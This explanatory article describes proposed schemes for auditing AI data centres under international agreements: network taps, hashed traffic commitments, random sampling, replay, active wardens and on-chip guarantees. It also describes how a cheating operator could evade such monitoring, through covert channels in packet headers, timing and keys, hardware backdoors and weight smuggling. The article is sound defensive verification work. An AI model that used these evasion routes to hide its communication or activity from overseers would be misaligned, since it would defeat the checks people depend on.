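# Auditing AI data centres through committed traffic records, random checks and replay

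## The problem and the parties

Auditing an AI data centre through committed traffic records is a proposed way for an outside party to check what a facility computes without seeing the data it computes on. The facility keeps copies of its own network traffic and gives the outsider only short cryptographic fingerprints of them. Later, the outsider picks some of the fingerprints at random. The facility must then produce the matching traffic and rerun the computations it declared to show that they account for it. Researchers have built some parts of this system and only described others.

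Much of the work starts from a hypothetical agreement between two rival states that certain large data centres will serve only approved AI models. Approved models are those that have passed agreed tests, for example of how much they help someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Each state has to convince the other that it is keeping the agreement. Neither will show a rival the most obvious evidence, which is the models themselves, the code that runs them, and the log of customers' requests and the responses. A model is a file that anyone with full access can copy.

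*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security: the *prover*, who runs the monitored hardware and declares how it was used, and the *verifier*, who checks those declarations without trusting the prover. In the two-state case, each state plays both roles. The prover might also be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier might be a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both third-party and mutual verification: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other.

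The verifier worries that the prover's declaration may be false or incomplete. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this problem from ordinary software testing. A developer can test a system it controls as much as it likes, but a verifier has to rely on the signals that another party's system sends out. Visiting the server room hardly helps, because a running server looks much the same whatever it computes. A prover could therefore declare the approved model and secretly serve a stronger one, or declare one training run honestly while running a second, undeclared one.

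The prover fears theft, because a full declaration would cover model weights, training and usage data, and training code, which make up most of an AI company's value. Baker and colleagues think the locations of data centres are much less sensitive (Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were). The verifier's tests could also leak secrets if their output is detailed enough, though a test that can return only "pass" or "fail" can reveal little.

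Measures that ease one of these fears can worsen the other, a problem that long predates AI. Early in 1963, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the parties signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks. The essay warns that this trade-off is self-reinforcing for AI. Each added measure of assurance may expose something valuable, while limits on exposure leave doubt that domestic opponents of the deal use to demand still more assurance. An audit through fingerprints is meant to provide more assurance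 with less exposure, though even a one-word verdict reveals something to the verifier.

### The computations and the traffic they leave

A large language model consists of its *weights*, which are a long list of numbers, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. Its input and output are *tokens*, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word in a fixed vocabulary. *Inference* means using a finished model. The chips use the weights $\theta$ and the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, to calculate a probability $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n;\theta)$ for every token in the vocabulary. They then pick one, usually with the help of a random number, append it to the text, and repeat. Anyone with the same weights, input, settings and random numbers can redo the calculation and should get the same answer, apart from small rounding differences.

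*Training* produces the weights. The software feeds in a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the error, and moves all the weights a little that way. In the simplest version

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the error on batch $t$ and $\eta$ is a small step size. A frontier developer repeats this step a great many times, on thousands of chips, over months. Along the way the software saves *checkpoints*: copies of the weights and of whatever else it needs to resume from that point after a crash. For an audit, checkpoints are useful because they cut a very long calculation into stretches. With one checkpoint, the code and the data that came next, a checker can recompute the following checkpoint and compare.

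A customer's request reaches the model, and the answer returns, over the facility's *frontend network*, the links that carry requests, responses and files into and out of a group of servers. A large model does not fit on one accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic AI models use), so several accelerators share it. They pass arrays of intermediate numbers, or tensors, to one another over the *backend network*, which is much faster than the frontend. Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and traffic inside it "east-west", terms that recur in this literature and that *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains.

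A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes. An answer of a thousand tokens, at four bytes per token, takes up four kilobytes, so the model is 500 million times as large as the answer. The data customers send and receive is also small compared with the work the chips do to produce the answers, which is why storing all of it is worth considering.

The fingerprints come from a *hash function*. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a *commitment*. If the prover gives the verifier the hash of a record today, it cannot substitute an altered record next month, because the hashes will not match. The verifier cannot recover the record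 from the hash unless it can guess the record's contents.

### One audit from start to finish

The outline below follows *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and uses one customer's request as its example.

A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a link between other machines, copies the request and the answer. The prover stores this copy, called the *record*, and the verifier gets only a signed hash of it. The prover also keeps a *manifest*, which lists the computation each record belongs to. The entry for this record names an approved model and its settings.

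Weeks later the verifier draws some hashes at random, including this one. The prover must now *open* the record by loading the stored traffic and the approved model's weights into an *auditing environment*, a set of isolated computers that let nothing out except an agreed verdict. The computers hash the record and check that the result equals the hash from weeks before. In the *replay*, they then run the approved model on the customer's request and compare the tokens with those in the record. If the prover had served some other model, the tokens would differ. The verifier receives only "match" or "no match" and never sees the request, the answer or the weights.

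The prover does not know in advance which records the verifier will sample. This is meant to deter what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects not to be caught.

Somebody still has to trust the tap and the auditing environment, and the two sides may disagree over who should supply them. The companion working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a system in which the only components both sides need to trust are analog ones simple enough to inspect. For the digital parts, it relies on redundant recomputation, cross-checks between devices and physical monitoring. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, would replace the recomputation if they ever require little enough computation. An alternative is to build the monitoring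 into the AI chips. Baker and colleagues credit on-chip features with the greatest transparency of any approach, but point out that both sides would then depend on a supplier that at least one of them may distrust, and that insecure chips already in service might need replacing.

### Four claims to verify

Whether such an audit would settle the dispute between the two states depends on what exactly they want to know. Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and reworked it until it split the broad claim, "this party's large-scale AI use follows the rules", into four narrower ones that together imply it. ("Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Theirs is a RAND working paper, informed by 18 expert interviews but without formal peer review.)

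One claim is that the declared uses are accurate, meaning that the prover did the training or inference it says it did. The audit's purpose is to test this claim, and such a test is called an *accuracy check*. Hashes fix the evidence before the prover knows which pieces will be checked, and replay shows whether the declared model, data and code could have produced it.

An accurate declaration can still describe a violation. A prover might openly declare a deployment that lacked a required approval, or list training data that includes forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices. So the verifier also has to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules. Replay provides assurance that the model under test is the one that answered the customers, rather than a harmless decoy kept for inspectors, but it does not show whether that model is dangerous. Once the real weights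 are in the auditing environment, the verifier can run its safety tests on them. Baker and colleagues concede that existing evaluations are limited. They add that designing good tests and running them confidentially are independent problems, since one could have a perfect set of tests and no confidential way to run it.

There is also the claim that the declared clusters did nothing else. A test of this claim is called a *completeness check*, and the audit only partly provides one. Traffic in the records that no declared computation explains is evidence of undeclared work. But chips can run for weeks on data already inside the cluster without sending anything over the tapped link, which leaves no record to check. Detecting such work requires other kinds of measurement, which have their own margins of error.

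The audit cannot help verify the last claim, that no undeclared clusters exist, because a secret data centre has no tap. Finding such a data centre depends on chip registries, inspections, satellite images, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

The split matters because of how a sensible cheat would behave. It would look for the claim that the verifier checks worst and break the agreement there, so Baker and colleagues put the chance that a whole regime catches a violation at roughly the smallest of the separate chances:

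$$P_{\text{caught}}\approx\min\left(p_{\text{accurate}},\,p_{\text{compliant}},\,p_{\text{nothing else}},\,p_{\text{no hidden clusters}}\right).$$

If, to use made-up numbers, a regime would catch 99 per cent of false declarations and 30 per cent of hidden clusters, it would catch a determined cheat about 30 per cent of the time, and better replay would not change that figure. The formula is a rule of thumb that leaves out a prover who splits undeclared work between a known facility and a hidden one, keeping each amount below the limit but the total above it. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the separate limits lower, for instance at half the overall limit.

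Some agreements need only part of the list. If one state promises another remote access to a particular model, the recipient needs little more than an accuracy check to confirm that the answers come from that model. *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement that needs nearly the whole list. In its worked example, the United States and China declare in advance every training run above some quantity of computation and accept monitoring of those runs, while both continue developing AI. Each side gets warning of what the other is doing. The main violation to fear is an undeclared run, which an audit of declared records is least able to detect.

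### Who wants such audits

Most proposals of this kind, including Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for monitoring training runs, treat AI as an arms-control problem. Much of the later work builds on Shavit's scheme. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement on AI is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group with American, Chinese and other members, explore what the two countries could and could not verify together, and draw lessons from the countries' past cooperation.

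The most debated proposal in 2026 was Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the plan as essentially an arms-control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that both can take the time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would all have to register and submit to inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt their work. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and somebody would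 have to be able to prove that these data centres run the code they claim to run.

That last requirement is an accuracy check on training, and the audit would fit there. The registration rules target hidden clusters, which the audit cannot reach. Several readers called the package a global panopticon. The blog replies that American drug factories and pharmacies are already subject to comparable registration and inspection for controlled medicines, and that the burden would fall on a few very large firms. Other critics do not single out the monitoring. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, objects mainly to the economics of the scenario around the plan, in which real output grows by 50 per cent in 2032.

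A less sweeping demand came from inside the industry that summer, when employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they recommend work on verification because it would make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. Verification is one of seven policy areas they think worth pursuing even if the worst risks never materialise.

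AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* summarises several levels of international agreement that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described in September in order of difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors would be harder still. Verification seems to get harder in much the same order. Under a testing rule, the verifier needs to know that the model in service is the one that passed, which replay can show. A speed limit would cover internal research, so the verifier would have to account for all of a company's computing, not only the part that serves customers.

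Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators office space, badges, company laptops and access like that of employees. That may work between a company and evaluators it has agreed to let in, but rival states seem unlikely to offer it to each other.

Anthropic has announced FlashProve, a tool that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a given response came from that model (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities*, November 2026). The company suggested that such proofs could be one of several tools for checking compliance with pacing requirements.

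### How ready the tools are

Even people who want technical tools for verifying AI workloads say the tools are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted in December, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that nobody could deploy them today. For now, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay shut. The tools would allow the data centres to turn back on. If that is right, progress on verification reduces what parties must give up under an agreement, and might make one more likely. David claims no expertise, used AI agents heavily for the research and for some of the writing, and recommends that readers start with Tom Milton's interview of 23 October 2026 on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

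Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risk, came to a similar conclusion that October in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects a deadly accident to lead Trump and Xi to demand an immediate stop, and says the United States today has no technology to confidently verify that China had complied.

Both statements, though not measurements, agree with what Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 after reviewing the mechanisms one by one. They found that a state could probably get around monitoring on or beside the chips until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. The technical work on nuclear verification had decades to mature. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda, who writes on nuclear policy, uses that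 history to advise preparing the technical side now, even while the political opening seems unlikely.

Some of that preparation is under way. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, to compare ways of giving third parties trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. The programme included recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues list three tasks that remain for monitoring by network tap. The first is to design suitable taps or find existing ones. The second is to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, to serve as the auditing environment. The third is to find a way to tell, from the data that accelerators exchange, that a cluster ran the claimed workload and no other.

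## Choosing where to record

The parties have to decide where in the data centre to put a tap before anyone can design a suitable one. A device beside a single accelerator could record almost everything the accelerator does, but it would have to keep up with very high data rates, and both sides would have to trust it. A device on the cable that leaves the building handles much less data but misses any traffic that stays inside.

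The table compares four recording points. Its figures come from a research note by Cankaya, which analyses a common building block of AI data centres made up of 32 servers holding 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 accelerators. This block is one kind of *pod*, a group of accelerators wired closely enough together to work on one model.

| Recording point | What passes | Approximate bandwidth | What an auditor could reconstruct | Cost to install |
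|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside or beside the chip | Everything that enters or leaves the chip, and perhaps its memory | 14 terabits per second per chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks | Each computation as it ran | New chips or sealed enclosures |
| The server's network cards | Requests and files, plus tensors exchanged with other servers | 3 terabits per second for a server with eight accelerators | Which server did which work, from sampled tensors | Up to about 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost |
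| The frontend links of a pod | Tokens, files and commands | 0.8 gigabits per second for 256 accelerators serving text | Each request and answer, and the pod that handled it | Well under 1 per cent of the pod's cost |
| The facility's outer link | The same traffic for all pods together | 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 accelerators | Requests and answers, though not always which pod handled them | About 0.01 per cent, even with 100 times the traffic |

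### Why the frontend comes first

Most designs start with the frontend because its traffic is small and easy to interpret. The tokens a replay needs cross the frontend in a form software can read, and so do the files and commands that set up a job.

Cankaya derives the bandwidth from throughput figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own models. Scaled to 256 accelerators, they give about 385,000 output tokens per second. Commercial services usually send each token to the customer in a wrapper of labels and identifiers, about 250 bytes in all, so the pod sends out

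$$385{,}000 \times 250\ \text{bytes} \approx 96\ \text{megabytes per second} \approx 0.77\ \text{gigabits per second}.$$

Almost all of that data is overhead, since the text itself averages about four bytes per token. Incoming prompts add less than two megabytes per second. A cheap ten-gigabit network card could handle the whole pod's traffic.

For 200,000 accelerators, the same arithmetic gives about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for traffic he cannot estimate. He then budgets for about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer configures) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, a total of $885,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with 200,000 accelerators in pods of this type, cost about $9.3 billion. The taps would add about 0.01 per cent to that cost.

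The factor of 100 is the weak point of this estimate because it is a guess. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists the composition of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre as an open research question. Software downloads, dataset transfers and backups could far exceed customer traffic. Still, if the parts needed scale with traffic, ten times more traffic than assumed would raise the cost only to about 0.1 per cent.

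The estimate also leaves out guards, cameras and labour, which may well cost more than the electronics. Retrofitting a tap also interrupts service, because the link is down while technicians reconnect the cables. Installers usually wait for a maintenance window, according to Gigamon, which sells taps. Once installed, the tap must be at least as reliable as the network around it, because a pod that sells 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million loses $100,000 in revenue for each day its only outside link is down.

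### Inference pods and training runs

An inference pod can sit inside a small perimeter. DeepSeek, for example, reads prompts on groups of four servers and generates answers on groups of 18, so several groups fit into one 256-accelerator pod. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate tensors within the pod, but only requests, answers and some administrative traffic need to cross the perimeter. Because inference needs so much less bandwidth across the perimeter than inside it, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* studies capping the bandwidth of links between groups of chips, which would block large training runs while still allowing inference.

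Training on many pods works differently. Each of $K$ pods holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient $g_t^{(k)}$ on its own share of the batch. Before anyone can update the weights, the pods have to average their results:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_t^{(k)}.$$

A gradient has one entry per weight, so for a trillion-weight model, each pod must share about two terabytes at every step. At 0.77 gigabits per second, the frontend link in Cankaya's example would need almost six hours to send that much data.

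An auditor checking a training run can draw the perimeter around every pod it uses, which may mean the whole cluster. The gradients then stay inside the perimeter, and the frontend taps record the incoming data, the commands and any checkpoints that leave. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the perimeters small and install much faster taps between pods. A large perimeter is cheaper, but it encloses more hardware that could do undeclared work without sending anything past a tap.

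### What backend taps would add

Many data centres have a separate storage network, which Cankaya counts as part of the backend. Taps there would show which weights a server loaded, which datasets a training run read and when it saved checkpoints. They could reveal that a server had loaded an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared one.

A 256-accelerator pod could saturate 25.6 terabits per second of storage links. Real traffic comes in bursts, so Cankaya assumes that several pods can share processors and provisions about three terabits per second per pod. The parts he lists cost $35,000 to $60,000 per pod, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the pod's cost of about $12 million. If the pod's optics do not suit a tap, replacing one set of transceivers adds about $40,000.

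The compute network, over which accelerators exchange tensors, is harder to record. Between pods it can carry about 200 terabits per second for each pod, more than 250,000 times the frontend figure. In a presentation on network equipment, Cisco (2026) similarly puts traffic for a rack at 3.2 to 12.8 terabits per second in a traditional frontend network and far more than 100 in an AI backend. Cisco also rates lost packets as critical in the backend and of low importance in the frontend.

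Cankaya proposes recording a small random sample of the traffic between pods instead of storing all of it. An optical splitter on every link would send a copy of the traffic to a switch, which would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Capturing 0.01 per cent of the traffic means handling 20 gigabits per second, which he thinks a single FPGA can do. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 per cent of the pod's cost.

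Such sparse samples could still be informative. One gradient tensor depends on a whole batch of training data, and one slice of the attention data that a model stores and reuses while writing an answer can identify a computation on tens of thousands of tokens. The operator cannot know which tensor the recorder will capture. An auditor can recompute the captured tensor from the declared checkpoint if the operator labels each tensor with its job, layer and step. Without labels, the auditor would have to search all the intermediate numbers of a replay for the sample.

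Backend taps can also miss traffic, because splitters work on optical fibre and the densest links run over copper. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 accelerators inside one rack by copper, and Nvidia plans a 576-accelerator version that Cankaya thinks could pretrain what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Copying a signal from copper requires electronics that read and resend it, and the cooperation of the company that makes the switch or signal booster. He expects it to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Google's pods of more than 9,000 accelerators raise a similar problem, because an entire frontier training run could fit inside one.

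A shortage of optical switches may also hold back deployment. Cankaya cites a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents for 2027, which would need about 390,000 optical selector switches at one for every 256 accelerators. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and the forecast he quotes for 2029 is just over 50,000. He therefore recommends starting with frontend taps and adding storage taps within about a year, while manufacturers expand production of optical parts.

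### Splitting light at high speed

A tap can be active or passive. An active tap receives the signal and sends it on again, which adds delay. The delay hardly matters on the frontend, because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. On the backend, delay slows the computation, so engineers would prefer a passive tap. This is a splitter, essentially two fused glass fibres, that diverts a small part of the light to a second cable. It adds practically no delay but leaves less light for the original receiver.

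Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), and a 3 dB loss means half the light is gone. Every link has a loss budget, the amount it can lose before the receiver starts to fail. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a chapter in a manufacturer's handbook, shows that these budgets shrank as speeds rose, starting from 12.5 dB for the first Ethernet standard in 1982. It also notes that the standards do not expressly allow for taps.

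According to Cankaya, the optical loss budget for one common 400-gigabit transceiver can be as low as 2.7 dB. Four cable connections use about 1.4 dB, and a splitter that diverts a tenth of the light uses up to about 0.8 dB. That leaves roughly 0.5 dB, the minimum margin he considers feasible. More direct cabling, with two connections instead of four, would recover 0.7 dB. He cites data from Meta's data centres showing that some links already receive much less light than most, and concludes that even a 0.5 dB loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a fleet. Diverting only a twentieth of the light is safer for the link but makes the copy harder to read.

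Link speed matters most when reading the copy. A 400-gigabit transceiver sends about 53 to 56 billion symbols per second (GBaud) on each of its four lanes. The monitor receives a tenth of the transceiver's light, at a power of −10 to −7 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). The best simple receiver that Cankaya found for this speed needs −9.7 dBm, so the copy is readable unless the transmitter is weak. The next generation of links runs at 112 GBaud, where the best comparable receiver needs −4.8 dBm. The copy would be 2 to 5 dB too weak, and an amplifier would probably be necessary.

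These are calculations from data sheets and laboratory results. Amodo Design, a hardware firm in Sheffield, has compared tap technologies in its own technical assessment, focusing on link budgets, reliability and latency. *A system overview* reports that the firm is now studying whether passive splitting works under realistic conditions between 53 and 112 GBaud. The answer will largely determine whether backend taps can be deployed quickly and affordably or an agreement has to rely on the frontend.

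Amodo is also building a pilot system for recomputation that includes network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The firm has a commercial interest in the idea, which its head, Tom Milton, acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* as "talking our own book". Amodo reportedly counted 17 lines of engineering work that the approach needs, of which only four were active, according to a summary in *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap.

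Taps are an old technology. Deutsche Börse uses 60 tap devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network, where European financial rules require such evidence. About 100 American telecommunications providers use Subsentio's passive probe for lawful interception. These examples show that taps can run for years on busy networks without disrupting them. They are weaker evidence that taps would work under an agreement between rival states. An exchange chooses and trusts its own equipment, and a telecommunications provider is not normally trying to defeat the probe with the resources of an intelligence service.

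### Monitoring inside the chip

Having the chips report on themselves might take less effort than copying the light that travels between machines. Some chips can already do so to a limited extent, using a *trusted execution environment*. This is a protected part of a processor that runs code the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and that signs a statement identifying that code.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys that sign the processor's reports. The processors could combine their records across a cluster and certify, say, that a training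 run used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. They could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a chip unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months.

The great advantage is coverage. Work that stays inside a copper rack, invisible to an optical tap, would still pass through the guarantee processor.

The usual objection is that rival states could not trust a shared chip. *A system overview* cites researchers who built a hidden backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits that an inspector could find. It also notes that in nuclear arms control, three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides trust have produced only extremely simple chips. Publishing the design is not enough, because someone still has to show that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues accept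 that the supply chain would have to satisfy all the relevant parties.

Taps contain chips too, but each side can rely on its own chips, so they need to share only the simple optical parts. Even so, *A system overview* says that securing a supply chain well enough to satisfy one government's own agencies takes years. The argument about trust is strongest for rival great powers. A company reporting to its own government, or two allies, might reasonably accept a signed statement from a chip that both already use.

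The other objection is that new AI chips take years to develop, and those already in service would lack the new features. This weakens as the stock of chips grows. Cankaya puts the stock at about 15 million H100-equivalents and cites an expected 100 million by 2027, so most of the computing power in use by then would come from chips not yet installed when he wrote. Those newer chips could have carried a monitoring feature if a finished design had existed, but Petrie and colleagues were still calling for the research to begin and expected early versions to compromise on security.

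The two approaches also overlap. Baker and colleagues classify flexible hardware-enabled guarantees as a kind of network tap, which makes sense because these use a processor that sits between a chip and the outside world. They add that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware close to the chip. Frontend taps look more realistic for an agreement that had to start within months. But if racks keep growing, the parties will probably also need monitoring near the chip.

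### The physical perimeter

All traffic between the monitored machines and the outside must pass through a tap, because even a perfect tap misses traffic sent over another cable. The verifier must be able to confirm that no traffic bypasses the taps without relying on the operator's network diagram.

CommScope's *Practical Considerations for Designing a Future-Ready AI Data Center* lists 72 fibre links to the backend and 36 for storage and the frontend in a typical NVL72 rack, plus four links for remote management and eight for administration. The management links carry little data, but they can carry commands. Some data centres also run different kinds of traffic through shared switches. Cankaya prefers physically separate networks because inspectors can follow a wire more reliably than they can interpret routing information that the operator's software produced.

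*A system overview* sets out what the parties would have to watch continuously:

- the people who enter or leave, and the devices they handle inside
- the cables to the taps and other sensors
- the outer boundary of the facility
- unusual radio or sound emissions from the servers.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and check who made each device. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

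People carrying hardware in and out deserve at least as much attention as exotic emissions such as radio leaks. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that produces 100 million tokens per second. Smuggling out even 0.01 per cent of its output would take at least 160 kilobits per second. The fastest radio leak from computer memory that he found in the literature reached about one kilobit per second at three metres, and a tenth of that at seven metres. By contrast, the weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. Operators would have to account for every drive, laptop and replacement part that crosses the boundary.

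*A system overview* leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Both questions need answers before deployment, since an operator who controls a tap's power supply can switch the tap off.

### Where encryption ends

Customers' requests cross the internet encrypted, so the tap's position also determines whether it records readable data. The available accounts differ on where the traffic is decrypted. According to Cankaya's research note, providers usually decrypt it at their own sites near the customer, so traffic at the data centre's boundary is often plaintext. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) says that traffic normally reaches the facility encrypted, because providers also encrypt it between their own sites, and that a gateway inside then decrypts it. Practice probably varies between companies,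 so an inspector would have to check each facility.

Cankaya and colleagues would put their tap, the Secure Gateway Device, just inside that gateway, where it records incoming plaintext and outgoing answers before the gateway encrypts them. Moving the tap inwards also moves the perimeter, so every connection from an accelerator to the gateway, or to anything beyond it, must pass through the tap.

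If the operator encrypts internal traffic as well, the tap can record the encrypted version. The operator keeps each session's key and gives it to the auditing environment after the session ends. But because keys should look random, an operator who chose them freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides might generate the keys jointly, so that neither controls the result.

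This does not work when the keys are held in a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep them from the operator. If the environment discards the keys after the session, nobody can decrypt the recording. Cankaya wrote that, as of April 2026, most frontier AI systems still ran on unencrypted internal networks, and Google's and Amazon's AI chips did not encrypt the links between them. Nvidia, however, planned to extend protected execution across its processors and their connections. On such hardware, the parties would have to leave the tapped links unencrypted or let an active tap decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, which would add complexity and some delay.

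## Recording the traffic and committing to it

A tap on the right cable must also turn the traffic into evidence that both sides accept. The prover must be sure that the verifier receives only fingerprints of the traffic, and the verifier must be sure that those fingerprints cover everything that crossed the cable. The most detailed design for this is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

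The device evens out the timing of messages and rewrites the parts of each message that nobody could check afterwards. It hashes the remaining content in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover an identical copy, and both sides store the hashes.

### Normalising the traffic

Computers send data over a network in packets, which on an Ethernet cable travel inside *frames*. Each packet has a *payload*, which is the content, and *headers*, which hold addresses and bookkeeping numbers. Replay can account for the payload of an answer but not for many of the header values, because the sender's software can set them freely. A prover could use them to encode a message.

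Port numbers, which distinguish a computer's connections, show how much data can leak this way. Someone who chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections per second, that is 125 bytes per second, or more than 10 megabytes per day. When the data centre opens a connection itself, for instance to fetch a dataset, its software typically picks from 28,232 ports, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits.

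The device therefore includes an *active warden*, a machine that receives every packet, overwrites the free fields and sends the packet on. The idea goes back to a 1984 puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape by letter. The warden in the puzzle reads every letter, and an active warden also changes them.

Some fields are easy to clean. The warden can set padding bytes to zero, since they only bring a frame up to its minimum length. Ports and starting sequence numbers need random values, because an outsider who can predict them may be able to hijack a connection. The warden also has to remember every substitution so that it can reverse it in the replies. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection from a starting value $s$ that the sender picks. If the warden replaces $s$ with $s'$, it must add $s'-s$ to the sequence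 number of every later packet in that direction and subtract the same amount from the acknowledgements that come back. Keeping track of this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

A server could also hide a message in the timing of its packets, sending one slightly early for a one and slightly late for a zero. To prevent this, the warden holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. Because the prover controls all the outgoing connections, it could also encode information in the order it sends packets to different customers. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the warden put the connections in a fixed order and send a fixed number of packets for each. Some information can still pass unrecorded, mostly through small variations in the answers.

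### Random values that neither side controls

Whoever supplies the warden's random numbers could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore produce the numbers together, by a *coin-flip protocol*. The prover's generator picks a number $a$ and the verifier's generator picks a number $b$. Each side sends the other a hash of its number. Once both hashes have arrived, both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. The warden then uses

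$$r=a\oplus b,$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If $a$ is random and the verifier had to fix $b$ without knowing $a$, then $r$ is random whatever the verifier chose, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Each side therefore has to trust only its own generator.

A hash of a single port number would not hide it, because a port number has only 65,536 possible values and the other side could hash them all and look for the match. Committing to a long list of numbers in one hash avoids this. A party that reveals last also learns the result before the other side does and could refuse to reveal if it dislikes the result, so the parties would have to treat a refusal as a fault.

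The generators prepare the numbers in bulk ahead of time, so the protocol adds no delay. The warden must use them in order. Both sides watch its output through splitters and can confirm that each packet carries the next number on the list, so neither side has to trust the warden.

### Binding and hiding

What remains after normalisation is the payload, and the device commits to it by hashing. For a record $x$ and a hash function $H$, the commitment is $c=H(x)$. A good commitment has two properties:

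- *Binding*: nobody can find a different record $x'$ with $H(x')=c$.
- *Hiding*: $c$ tells the verifier nothing about $x$ that it did not already know.

Ordinary checksums are not binding. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* demonstrates this with CRC32, which network equipment uses to catch accidental errors. In its example, a forger adjusts six characters of padding so that a message transferring 1,000 to Alice and another transferring 9,000 have the same checksum.

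The hash also has to be long enough that two different records are unlikely to share one by chance. With $N$ possible hashes, the first such match comes after about $\sqrt{\pi N/2}$ records. A 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million frames per second. At that rate, the first match would come after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

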